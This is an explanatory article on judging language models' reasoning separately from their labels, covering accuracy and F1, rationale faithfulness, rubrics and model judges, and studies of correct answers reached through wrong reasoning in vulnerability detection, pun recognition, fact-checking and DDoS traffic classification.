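# Evaluating the reasoning quality of language models beyond classification accuracy

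## Labels, rationales and rubrics

Evaluating a language model's reasoning quality means judging the explanation it writes for an answer separately from whether the answer is right. Much of this work concerns classification, in which the model assigns an item to one category from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a record of network activity as an attack or normal traffic, or a comment as hateful or not. The category it picks is the label. Evaluators test the model on items for which they already have the correct label, called the reference label.

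A large language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. To classify an item, it reads the item as text and writes the label as text, often with an explanation around it. *Rethinking On-Device LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a typical prompt, for classifying DDoS attacks (distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target with traffic). The prompt first describes nine measured features of the traffic in words. It then limits the answer to five types of flood and requires the model to give it exactly once, in a fixed pattern that begins "The answer is". Finally, it tells the model to reason by checking packet size and rate, then the protocol, then, for TCP traffic, the control flags in the packets. A program can extract the label from the fixed line and compare it with the reference, but the rest of the output goes unscored unless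 an evaluator chooses to assess it.

### Scoring the label

With two possible labels there are four outcomes. Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs via a Structured Prompt Framework*, define them for attack detection. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the model labels as an attack, and a true negative (TN) is normal traffic that it labels as normal. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm. A false negative (FN) is a missed attack. Here are invented counts for 1,000 traffic records, of which 100 are attacks:

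| | Model answers "attack" | Model answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 records) | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) |
| Normal traffic (900 records) | 40 (FP) | 860 (TN) |

The four standard scores all come from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 940 / 1,000 = 0.94.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67.
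- Recall, the share of attacks that the model catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73.

Accuracy alone can mislead when one category is rare. A model that answered "normal" every time would have an accuracy of 0.90 on these records but a recall of zero, because it would catch no attacks. Zhou and colleagues also point out that errors in precision and recall have different consequences, since false alarms use up analysts' time, while a missed attack can bring a service down. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a task has more than two labels, evaluators usually compute F1 for each label, treating all the others as negative, and then often take the plain average (macro-averaged F1).

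These are label-level metrics. The formulas contain four counts, and no count changes if the model's explanation changes.

### Rationales and chains of thought

A rationale is the written explanation that a model gives for its label. It may come before or after the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems in which one model learns to produce both together. If the label comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it, though the explanation may still be accurate. If the explanation comes first, the model generates the label with that text as part of its input, so the explanation could have affected the label but may not have.

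The best-known kind of rationale that a model writes before its answer is the chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They put a few worked examples in the prompt, including the steps, so that the model would write out its own steps in the same way. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, reached the best accuracy then on record on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a rise from 16% to 47% on the same problems and describes the technique as having since become standard.

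Researchers adopted the chain of thought because it raised scores. They also began to treat it as an explanation, since its steps are written in plain language that anyone can read. But steps that help a model reach the right answer are not necessarily a true or complete account of how it got there, so an evaluator who wants to rely on them as an explanation has to check whether they are.

### Rubrics and model judges

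Checking a rationale requires a standard, such as a rubric. A rubric is a fixed set of criteria with described score levels, which a person or a model applies. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for language model rubrics: criteria in explicit natural language, an organised structure, units that do not depend on each other, and wording that lets different evaluators reproduce the result.

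Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the grading. With a holistic rubric, graders give a rationale one overall grade. With an analytic rubric, they give several grades, such as one for the evidence and another for the structure. With an atomic rubric, they answer yes-or-no questions. For a rationale that explains why a traffic record looks like an attack, one question might be whether it mentions the packet rate. The rubric that Zhou and colleagues gave to two human reviewers is analytic, with separate scores for evidence grounding, faithfulness, structural compliance and taxonomy alignment.

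*RubricHub* (2026) treats a rubric as a list of weighted criteria, so some can count more than others. It separates criteria that a simple program can check, such as word count or a required format, from those that need a grader that can read the response, such as depth of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish output-level rubrics, which cover the final response, from process-level rubrics, which cover the intermediate steps. Process-level rubrics matter for rationales because a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic, which an evaluator who grades only the answer will miss.

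When human readers are too slow or too expensive, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice and described three ways to do it. The judge can choose the better of two answers, grade a single answer, or grade an answer with the help of a reference solution. When comparing chatbot answers, GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But on mathematics, it sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a problem that it could solve when asked directly.

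Agreement and consistency do not guarantee that a judge's assessments are sound. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a much larger comparison of judges, found that judges with high consistency on repeated runs often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one kind of material may not do well on another.

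### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

A rationale can be good in at least three senses, and a great deal of confusion in this literature comes from running them together.

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader. Input faithfulness is whether the input supports every claim in the rationale. Causal faithfulness is whether the rationale describes what produced the model's answer.

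A rationale can be faithful to the input without being causally faithful, and vice versa. In a hypothetical example, a traffic record lists 9,000 packets per second, and a model labels it an attack, explaining that this rate is suspicious. The rationale is plausible, and it is faithful to the input because the rate matches the record. But it is causally unfaithful if the model was responding to the port number and would have given the same label at any packet rate. If the model instead misreads the rate as 90,000, bases its label on that figure and reports it, the rationale is causally faithful but not faithful to the input.

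Papers use the word "faithfulness" for both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both meanings. In research on text generation, the word traditionally means support from the input, while in research on reasoning it means an accurate reflection of the process behind the prediction. *HumaniBench* (2025) scores faithfulness from 0 to 100 based only on agreement with a source text. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) combines both meanings in one definition, under which a rationale is judged by whether it is supported by "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". A single score under that definition is hard to interpret, because the misread traffic record above would pass on one half and fail on the other.

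A model can correctly cite a document that it didn't use to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines this problem in systems that supply a model with documents and have it cite them. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may take "Berlin" from the first document and cite it. It may also produce "Berlin" from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The output is identical in both cases.

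Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot assess an explanation's causal faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human scores based on such readings measure plausibility. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge may trust the explanation without good reason.

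Input faithfulness is different because a reader can check each claim against the record. Zhou and colleagues' faithfulness score measures this kind of faithfulness. Reviewers looked for invented claims and for assumptions the data didn't support. A high score is decent evidence that a model sticks to its input, but it provides no evidence about what drove the label.

### How evaluators judged explanations before

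Before models routinely generated explanations in prose, an explanation was usually a set of highlighted words. For a film review labelled "negative", a model might highlight "dull" and "far too long". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with human highlights and proposed standard ways to score a model's highlights.

One way to score the words a system highlights is to measure their overlap with the words a human highlighted. The evaluator divides the number of words that both highlighted by the number that either did, and counts a match if the result is above one half. A looser version computes precision, recall and F1 over individual words. Overlap measures plausibility, meaning whether the system picked words a person would have picked.

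Researchers also tested explanations by deletion, an early test of causal faithfulness. They remove the words an explanation highlights and run the model again. If the model's probability for its original label falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the words evidently mattered, and the drop of 0.55 is the explanation's comprehensiveness. They then run the model on only the highlighted words. If the probability is still 0.85, those words were nearly enough by themselves, and the loss of 0.05 is the sufficiency score, where lower is better.

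Agreement with human highlights and comprehensiveness can rank explanations of the same model differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared two explanation methods on film reviews. One used attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much it draws on each word. The other, LIME, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Attention matched the human highlights better, scoring 0.42 against LIME's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.19 against 0.13.

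Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that researchers have commonly measured plausibility either by a text's similarity to human explanations or by asking people to rate it directly. Sun lists fluency, coherence, factual correctness and helpfulness among the qualities people usually rate in prose explanations, and notes that the cost often limits such studies to a small sample.

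Free-text rationales made evaluation harder. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The correct choice is "have fun", and the human rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Highlighting words in the question could not supply that rationale, because the missing step is general knowledge. Highlights are also inadequate for much toxic language because, as Mothilal and colleagues observe, the offence may not be in any particular words.

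Word overlap with a reference explanation fails as a measure of quality because one answer can have many good explanations, which may share hardly any wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose not to report BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, because it correlates poorly with human scores and measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

Deletion cannot test a free-text rationale because, as Sun explains, the rationale was never part of the input. Testing the rationale by itself, as the sufficiency score does, also works poorly. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to choose the answer from a human-written rationale alone and another to choose it from the rationale and the question together. On one set of commonsense questions, the first was right 69% of the time and the second 81%. The gap does not mean that the rationales were bad, because a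 good explanation normally assumes that the reader has seen the question. On a second task, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the gap was only about one percentage point.

Human ratings can also be used for prose, within the limits that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, but they lose detail, especially in the now common format where a rater reads two responses and picks one. This format records only which response the rater preferred, so Li and colleagues tried to recover the reasons behind such choices on mathematical and logical questions. They scored each response on 12 attributes and used a statistical model to test which attributes predicted the rater's choice. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors.

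## What accuracy and F1 leave out

Suppose two models both get the results in the traffic example above, catching 80 of the 100 attacks. No label-level metric can separate them. Reviewers then read the rationales for the 100 attacks and sort each answer by whether the label was correct and whether the reasoning was sound. With invented counts for models A and B, the result might be:

| | Sound reasoning | Wrong or unsupported reasoning |
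|---|---|---|
| Correct label ("attack") | A: 72, B: 36 | A: 8, B: 44 |
| Wrong label ("normal") | A: 5, B: 2 | A: 15, B: 18 |

Model A gave sound reasoning for 72 of its 80 detections, and Model B for only 36. The other detections are lucky hits, meaning correct labels with wrong or unsupported reasoning. The two models are equally useful as alarms, but if a security team uses the explanations to decide what to block, Model B's will mislead it on more than half of the attacks the model detects.

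Conversely, a model can reason soundly but give the wrong label. It might correctly describe thousands of near-identical packets arriving from many sources, explain that this pattern fits a flood, and then answer "normal".

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, turned the correct-label row into a metric:

lucky hit rate = true positives with wrong reasoning / all true positives

The rate is 8 / 80 = 10% for Model A and 44 / 80 = 55% for Model B. Sun and Meng's own task was finding security flaws in code. They left out correct "safe" answers because only a flawed function has a documented flaw to compare the explanation with.

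### Security flaws found for the wrong reasons

Code is a good domain for counting how often a model reaches the right label through faulty reasoning. When developers fix a publicly reported vulnerability, they leave a description of the flaw and a record of the lines they changed, so an evaluator can check the model's reasoning as well as its label.

Sun and Meng tested three models on 100 such vulnerabilities from Python projects, using two setups. In the simpler setup, the model received only the suspect function. In the other, called DREA, it could also send a smaller model to search the rest of the project for evidence. GPT-4.1 then judged each explanation against the public description and the fix. It checked whether the explanation identified the right type of flaw, piece of code and root cause, and whether it correctly described how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

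| Model | Setup | Flaws detected (of 100) | Detected with correct reasoning | Lucky hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA has much higher recall than GPT-5.2 with DREA, detecting 80 flaws to GPT-5.2's 53. But each model detected 36 flaws for the right reasons, so DeepSeek's entire advantage comes from flaws it detected for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek also raised more false alarms, flagging 45% of the repaired functions compared with GPT-5.2's 28%.

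The lucky hit rate can mislead as well. DREA raised DeepSeek's rate from 41% to 55%, which looks like worse reasoning, but the model also found 13 more flaws for the right reasons. Sun and Meng attribute the increase to the additional detections, which tended to be harder cases. An evaluator should therefore report the number of correctly reasoned detections alongside the rate.

The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. On 50 sampled cases, it agreed with two security researchers 96% and 94% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 92% of the time. However, it was strictly instructed to mark reasoning as wrong if the model described a plausible flaw other than the documented one, so a few of the lucky hits could be correct reports of flaws that nobody had recorded. Most of them probably aren't, since Sun and Meng noticed that when models failed, they often blamed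 "insufficient input validation" whatever the actual flaw was.

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with ten models and 114 vulnerabilities, each in a flawed and a repaired version. Each model judged all 228 samples under two prompts, one with only the code and its context, and the other also naming the type of vulnerability to look for. This produced 4,560 verdicts, each with a stated root cause.

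GPT-5 drafted the reference root causes from bug reports, fixes and developers' discussions. For 100 of the vulnerabilities, two security experts worked out the cause without seeing the draft, and their conclusions agreed with it every time. For the other 14, where the evidence was in doubt, experts determined the cause manually. GPT-5 also judged whether each model's root cause matched the reference. Experts checked a sample of 400 judgements and found an error rate of 9% on mismatches and 1.5% on matches.

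Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% when the models saw only code and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. The 2,394 include correct "safe" verdicts, so the 30.3% is not a lucky hit rate in Sun and Meng's sense.

The 30.3% figure comes from a task the models did poorly. They were right on 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts, or 52.5%, and half of the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have done almost as well. When models have so little skill at a task, many of their correct verdicts will be close to guesses, and the explanations for them will often be wrong. The figure is alarming for anyone who uses these models to review code, but it is a poor estimate for tasks that models do well.

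In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a function could read past the end of a block of memory because of how it copied text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a different line and described the faulty copying step as good practice. A developer who followed that report would change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

Lu and colleagues computed a second score, reasoning F1, which counts a detection with the wrong root cause as a miss. Three of the strongest models, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had ordinary F1 scores of around 60% to 65% but reasoning F1 scores between about 29% and 50%. The small model Llama 3.1 8B, given only code, had a recall of more than 80% under ordinary scoring and less than 10% under the stricter scoring.

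Lu and colleagues sorted 2,846 wrong explanations by type of error and found that models usually misread how real code behaved or reasoned badly from it, for instance by ignoring a safety check that refuted the conclusion. Made-up variables and functions were less common, so a reviewer who looked only for invented details would pass many explanations that point to the wrong cause.

### Right labels from surface patterns

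A model can get a label right by detecting a pattern that usually goes with it. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) studied this with puns in *Pun Unintended*. They asked seven models whether a short text contained a pun and, if so, which word carried it and which second word it evoked. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the two words are "sail" and "sale". A model scored one point for each correct word.

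Zangari and Marcuzzo report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong reason for at least 20% of the puns they detected. For weaker models, the share was as high as 40%. These figures are rough because they come from average word scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.8 points out of 2 on an older collection of puns, which implies an error rate nearer 10%, and 1.5 on newly collected puns. Matching words is also a narrow test, since a model could name both words and still misunderstand the joke.

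Many jokes in the older collection follow a formula, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six formulas and found that 171 of the 173 test texts containing one were puns. A model could therefore take a shortcut, answering "pun" whenever a text contained a formula, and almost always be right. The researchers then built a new set in which only half of the formulaic texts were puns, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 97.9% to 79.7%.

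Researchers also replaced the key word in 200 working puns so that the joke failed. GPT-4o correctly rejected between about a third and three-fifths of the altered sentences, depending on the kind of replacement. One original pun was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", a play on "drag on". When "wyvern" replaced "dragon", a model still called the sentence a pun and explained it as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which don't sound alike or fit the sentence.

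Surface changes to code also made the models' reasoning about it worse. Lu and colleagues changed 100 small test programs in ways that left the flaw intact, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, the models' average reasoning F1 fell from about 53% to about 27%, so some of the correct explanations had evidently depended on the code looking familiar.

Models can also rank differently once someone reads their explanations. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on classifying WhatsApp messages as positive, negative or neutral. The messages came from health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi, who mixed English, Swahili and local slang. On the 6,121 messages that both human annotators labelled the same way, the small open model Mistral-7B tied with GPT-4-32k for the highest F1, at 0.90.

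Two annotators then rated 480 explanations for faithfulness, cultural fit, logic and clarity. GPT-4-32k scored close to the maximum and Mistral-7B came last. A GPT-4 judge also ranked Mistral-7B last but gave higher scores overall. The sample has about 30 explanations per model for each type of message, which is enough to reveal a large gap but not to rank models with similar scores.

Ochieng and colleagues also rewrote messages to reverse their sentiment. Mistral-7B's score, which here was F1 multiplied by the share of messages it labelled, fell from 0.89 to 0.47. Almost all of the fall occurred because Mistral-7B returned a valid label for only 48% of the rewritten messages, so the lower score adds little evidence of shallow reasoning.

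### Steps that do not support the label

A rationale can also be partly good. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied misinformation detection by having large models label claims as real or fake and write out the steps behind each label, typically more than ten. They then applied a version of DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test to the rationale itself, removing one step at a time. A step supported the label if removing it lowered the model's probability for that label, and worked against the label if removing it raised the probability.

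When a label was correct, an average of 42.85% of the reasoning steps worked against it, and most steps had an effect close to zero. When a label was wrong, 41.55% of the steps worked against it, pushing towards the right answer. These shares are nearly equal, so by this measure an evaluator can infer almost nothing about how many steps support a label from whether the label is correct.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many of a rationale's strongest steps were needed to match the probability that the full rationale gave. Two steps were enough for about 2.8% of the rationales behind correct labels, and four for about 12.9%. Because people often need only a couple of key facts to recognise a false claim, they conclude that few of the rationales are sufficient.

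That conclusion seems too strong as a verdict on the reasoning. The test measures how a text affects a model, and a true, relevant step can lower the probability by raising a fair doubt. A human fact-checker might want to read that step. Wang and colleagues were choosing rationales to train a smaller model, and measuring the effect on a model makes sense for that purpose. They have a good case that selecting training examples by correct labels alone lets in a lot of text that contributes nothing.

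### Good reasons for the wrong label

Label-level metrics also give no credit for good reasoning that ends in the wrong label. Of the 400 explanations that experts checked for Lu and colleagues, 14 correctly analysed a repair or raised a different concern, even though the model had called the repaired code vulnerable. Lu and colleagues counted these answers as correct in their reasoning scores. Sun and Meng instead counted any flagged repaired function as a false alarm, even if the model had pointed to a different flaw, so the same answer could be scored differently under the two protocols.

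In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model is given an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and labels the image persuasive or unpersuasive. In one example, a model answers "persuasive" and cites a coffee machine as its reason, but the reference label is "unpersuasive". The machine is in the image, but the inference from it to the label is weak, because an image can contain a coffee machine without making anyone want to use one. A reviewer would pass this rationale if they scored only its grounding in the image, but might fail it if they scored the argument.

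Lee and colleagues also found that grounding and label scores can move in opposite directions. When they rewarded the small model Phi-3.5-Vision only for correct final answers, it had the lowest F1 of any version of the model (0.635) but the highest share of rationales that the image supported (0.751). When they trained it on rationales from a larger model, F1 rose to 0.746 and the supported share was 0.703. With another small model, Qwen2.5-VL, training on rationales gave the best result on both measures.

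The evidence from Phi-3.5-Vision is weak, because the GPT-5 judge that scored grounding was barely better than chance at matching human labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported rationales) was 0.57, where guessing would give 0.50. Lee and colleagues later raised this to 0.80 by using clearer instructions, worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

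Sometimes the reference label is open to dispute. Ochieng and colleagues' annotators disagreed about the message "U can't see the future but God can". One called it neutral because it lacks strong personal emotion, while the other called it positive because the speaker expresses trust in God. Both reasons are defensible, so if the researchers had adopted either label as the reference, a model that argued well for the other would have counted as wrong.

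### When flawed explanations go with wrong labels

Correct answers with flawed reasoning appear to be much rarer in some tasks. In *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), eleven models each fact-checked 2,000 Chinese news claims and explained their verdicts. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from established fact-checking sites and found 4,891 flawed. Of these, 4,463 (91%) accompanied wrong verdicts and 428 accompanied correct ones. Even if the models had been right only half the time, those 428 would be less than 4% of their correct verdicts.

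The contrast with the 30.3% for code probably has several causes. One is that a fact-checking verdict and its explanation often have nearly the same content. One model accepted a false report that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people, and supported its verdict with a police report that did not exist. A model that rejected the story could have correctly explained its verdict just by saying that no such killings took place. With code, the answer "vulnerable" is compatible with many root causes, and the reference usually includes only one. The studies also used different standards, since Guo and colleagues' annotators looked for definite faults, while Lu and colleagues' judge required a match with one specific cause.

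The flaws also differed somewhat between correct and wrong verdicts. Fabricated or incorrect facts made up 47% of the flaws in explanations for correct verdicts and 64% of those for wrong ones. The model contradicted itself or the claim it was checking in a third of the flawed explanations for correct verdicts, compared with 12% for wrong ones.

### The case for label metrics

Guo and colleagues' result gives some support to label-level metrics. If nearly all flawed explanations in a task accompany wrong labels, improving F1 will probably also remove most of the flawed explanations.

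Label metrics are also cheap. Once the reference labels exist, a program can compare them with a model's answers for almost nothing. Judging explanations costs more. Lee and colleagues estimate that having three people spend a minute each on a rationale costs about $0.60, and having GPT-6 Astra judge it costs about $0.017. At those rates, scoring the 4,560 explanations in Lu and colleagues' test would cost roughly $2,700 with people and $78 with the model. Security experts would charge far more than the $12 an hour that Lee and colleagues assumed.

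Label scores are also easier to reproduce and compare. Two teams with the same predictions and reference labels will compute the same F1, but their lucky hit rates could differ because they used different judges or because one accepted a plausible flaw that the other rejected. The shared reference labels may still be questionable, as the Nairobi messages show.

In some systems nobody reads the reasons. A filter that automatically drops suspicious traffic, for example, acts on the label alone, so its evaluator can reasonably ignore the rationales as long as the test data resemble the traffic the filter will meet. Label metrics can also help check for shortcuts. Zangari and Marcuzzo changed the test texts and used ordinary precision and accuracy scores to show that the models relied on joke formulas.

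Evaluators who rely on labels need to choose the right metric, particularly when a model reasons before it answers. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models ran more checks than other models and were more likely to call claims fake, because a single failed check could decide the label. This raised their recall on fake claims, but gpt-oss-120b, a strong reasoning model, was worse overall at detecting misinformation than ordinary models of similar size.

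*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes a different trade-off in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning raised overall accuracy but could lower recall when the limit on false positives was strict. For example, an operator might use a detector that flags items scoring above a threshold, and accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless items. If reasoning makes the model give very high scores to more than 1% of harmless items, the operator has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and the detector then misses real cases with lower scores. The operator might do better with reasoning turned off, and could check by comparing recall at the 1% limit with and without it.

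## A four-part manual rubric tested on network attack detection

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Turku in Finland designed their four-part rubric for an April 2026 study. They tested whether a carefully structured prompt makes language models better at detecting DDoS attacks and at explaining what they detect. Accuracy was enough to measure detection, but two researchers read the explanations and scored them by hand.

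Zhou and colleagues were mainly interested in local models, which an organisation runs on its own computers to keep sensitive data in-house. Local models are usually smaller than the commercial ones available online. The researchers argue that local models also depend more on the prompt, because they lack the hidden instructions and safeguards that a commercial provider adds.

### The data and the models

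The traffic data came from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. The data describe a software-defined network, in which a central program, the controller, sets how all the switches forward traffic. Zhou and colleagues took 400 rows with 23 columns, one of which labels the traffic as normal (0) or an attack (1).

The Kaggle data appear to be a copy of *DDOS attack SDN Dataset*, which Ahuja, Singal and Mukhopadhyay (2020) produced with a network emulator. They built ten simulated networks, ran ordinary traffic and three kinds of flood attack through them for 250 minutes, and recorded 104,345 rows. They monitored each flow (a stream of packets from one machine to another) every 30 seconds. The columns include the protocol, the source and destination addresses, counts of packets and bytes, and the data rates at the switch port.

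Conventional classifiers can label this data very accurately. Haque, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing DDoS Detection in SDNs Through Machine Learning Models*, trained several on 80% of what seems to be the same dataset. Two of them, random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, labelled all the remaining rows correctly. Simpler methods do worse. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached only 77% in Malik, Naz and colleagues' (2026) *Intelligent DDoS Attack Detection in Software-Defined Networks Using Explainable Machine Learning*. The best language model in the Turku study reached 93.3% with no training on the dataset. That is respectable, but a tree-based classifier is the better choice for anyone who only needs labels for this kind of traffic, so the case for using a language model here depends on its explanations.

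Zhou and colleagues report results for eleven models. The smallest is Gemma 2B, with about 2 billion parameters, and the largest local one is Llama 70B. They also included ChatGPT-5.1, which runs online. They tested each model with four prompts, two written by the researchers and two by ChatGPT. In each pair, one prompt used the researchers' framework and the other did not.

### The prompt framework

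The framework is a checklist of 16 factors that a prompt should contain. They fit into its four groups roughly like this:

| Group | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Context and scope | Act as a security analyst; stay within the task; use only this dataset; avoid unstated assumptions; infer nothing beyond the data |
| Evidence | Cite evidence for each inference; tie the reasoning to measured features; justify calling anything an anomaly |
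| Reasoning structure | Write an observation, then evidence, then a conclusion; go step by step; limit the length of the reasoning; acknowledge uncertainty; check the final answer |
| Security analysis | Match the reasoning to a known type of attack; put relevant features ahead of noise; use trends over time to identify anomalies |

The context and structure factors go into the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. The evidence and security factors go into the user prompt, which contains the specific request. Commercial services usually provide their own system prompt, but anyone who runs a local model has to supply one.

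The factor about trends fits the data poorly. Each row describes one flow at one moment, so a single row contains no trend, and a model given one row and told to reason from trends may invent one. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they gave the models single rows or batches.

### What the reviewers scored

Zhou and colleagues define the four dimensions as follows:

- Evidence grounding is whether the model explicitly ties its reasoning to observable features of the dataset, such as traffic rates, entropy measures or flow statistics.
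- Faithfulness is input faithfulness, or whether the explanation stays within the data.
- Structural compliance is whether the explanation follows the pattern of observation, evidence and conclusion.
- Taxonomy alignment is whether the model's category matches an established type of DDoS attack and whether key traffic features support it.

Both reviewers scored each dimension on an ordinal scale, where a higher number is better but the steps between numbers need not be equal. The final score is the average of the two reviewers' scores.

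The paper doesn't give the rubric's scale or describe what earns each score. The averages range from 0.70 to 1.86, so the reviewers probably chose between 0, 1 and 2. But another team could not apply the rubric in the same way without knowing, for example, whether one invented detail lowers an explanation's score by one point or two, so the rubric does not meet Chen and colleagues' standard of reproducible wording.

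The definitions also don't fully fit the dataset. The definition of evidence grounding includes entropy, which here would measure how varied the traffic is, but Ahuja and colleagues list no entropy column. A model that cited a row's entropy value would have had to calculate it from other data or invent it.

Taxonomy alignment is harder to apply than its definition suggests, because the dataset's labels only distinguish attacks from normal traffic. The reviewers had to work out for themselves which of the framework's three types each attack belonged to. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, defines these types by target: volumetric attacks are meant to use up bandwidth, protocol attacks exploit weaknesses in network protocols, and application attacks exploit weaknesses in particular applications or services.

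They could have done this from the protocol column. Mahar, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning approach for detecting DDoS attacks in software-defined networks*, ran the same kinds of flood on a similar simulated network. They class UDP and ICMP floods as volumetric, and floods of TCP connection requests, known as SYN floods, as protocol attacks. By that division, the Turku data contain no application attacks. Normal traffic, which makes up 61% of the full dataset by Haque and colleagues' count, has no attack type. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how the reviewers scored taxonomy alignment for a normal row.

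### One record, three explanations

Here is an invented attack record, using columns like those in the dataset:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Protocol | UDP |
| Source address | 10.0.0.4 |
| Destination address | 10.0.0.9 |
| Packets in 30 seconds | 60,000 |
| Bytes in 30 seconds | 60,000,000 |
| Packet rate | 2,000 per second |
| Data rate received at the port | 16,000 kilobits per second |

Suppose three models all answer "attack", with these explanations:

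- Model A: "Observation: one UDP flow sent 60,000 packets in 30 seconds. Evidence: the packet rate is 2,000 per second, and the port is receiving 16,000 kilobits per second. Conclusion: this is a volumetric attack, because the flow is consuming bandwidth."
- Model B: "The flow sends 2,000 packets per second and the port is receiving 16,000 kilobits per second, which points to an attack. Since the packets use UDP, it is a protocol attack."
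- Model C: "Observation: the traffic is abnormal. Evidence: the packets come from thousands of forged addresses. Conclusion: this is a volumetric attack."

If 0 means that an explanation fails a criterion, 1 that it partly meets it and 2 that it fully meets it, a reviewer might give these scores:

| | Label | Evidence grounding | Faithfulness | Structural compliance | Taxonomy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
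| Model A | Correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | Correct | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | Correct | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Model B reports the numbers correctly but misunderstands the category. An attack is not a protocol attack just because it uses a protocol, since every network attack does. Its structure score is 1 because the evidence comes before the conclusion but there is no separate observation. Model C follows the format perfectly and names the right category, but the record lists only one source address, and nothing else in the explanation supports the category. A security team that relied on Model C's explanation would prepare to filter thousands of addresses when it could block one.

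Model A's full score for faithfulness is disputable. The record does not include the port's capacity or the usual level of traffic, so a strict reviewer might call "consuming bandwidth" an unsupported assumption. The framework's instruction to infer nothing beyond the data strengthens that objection. But no single row can establish that 2,000 packets per second is abnormal, so a model has to assume something about normal traffic. A reviewer who applied the rule literally would have to mark down almost every explanation that reached a verdict.

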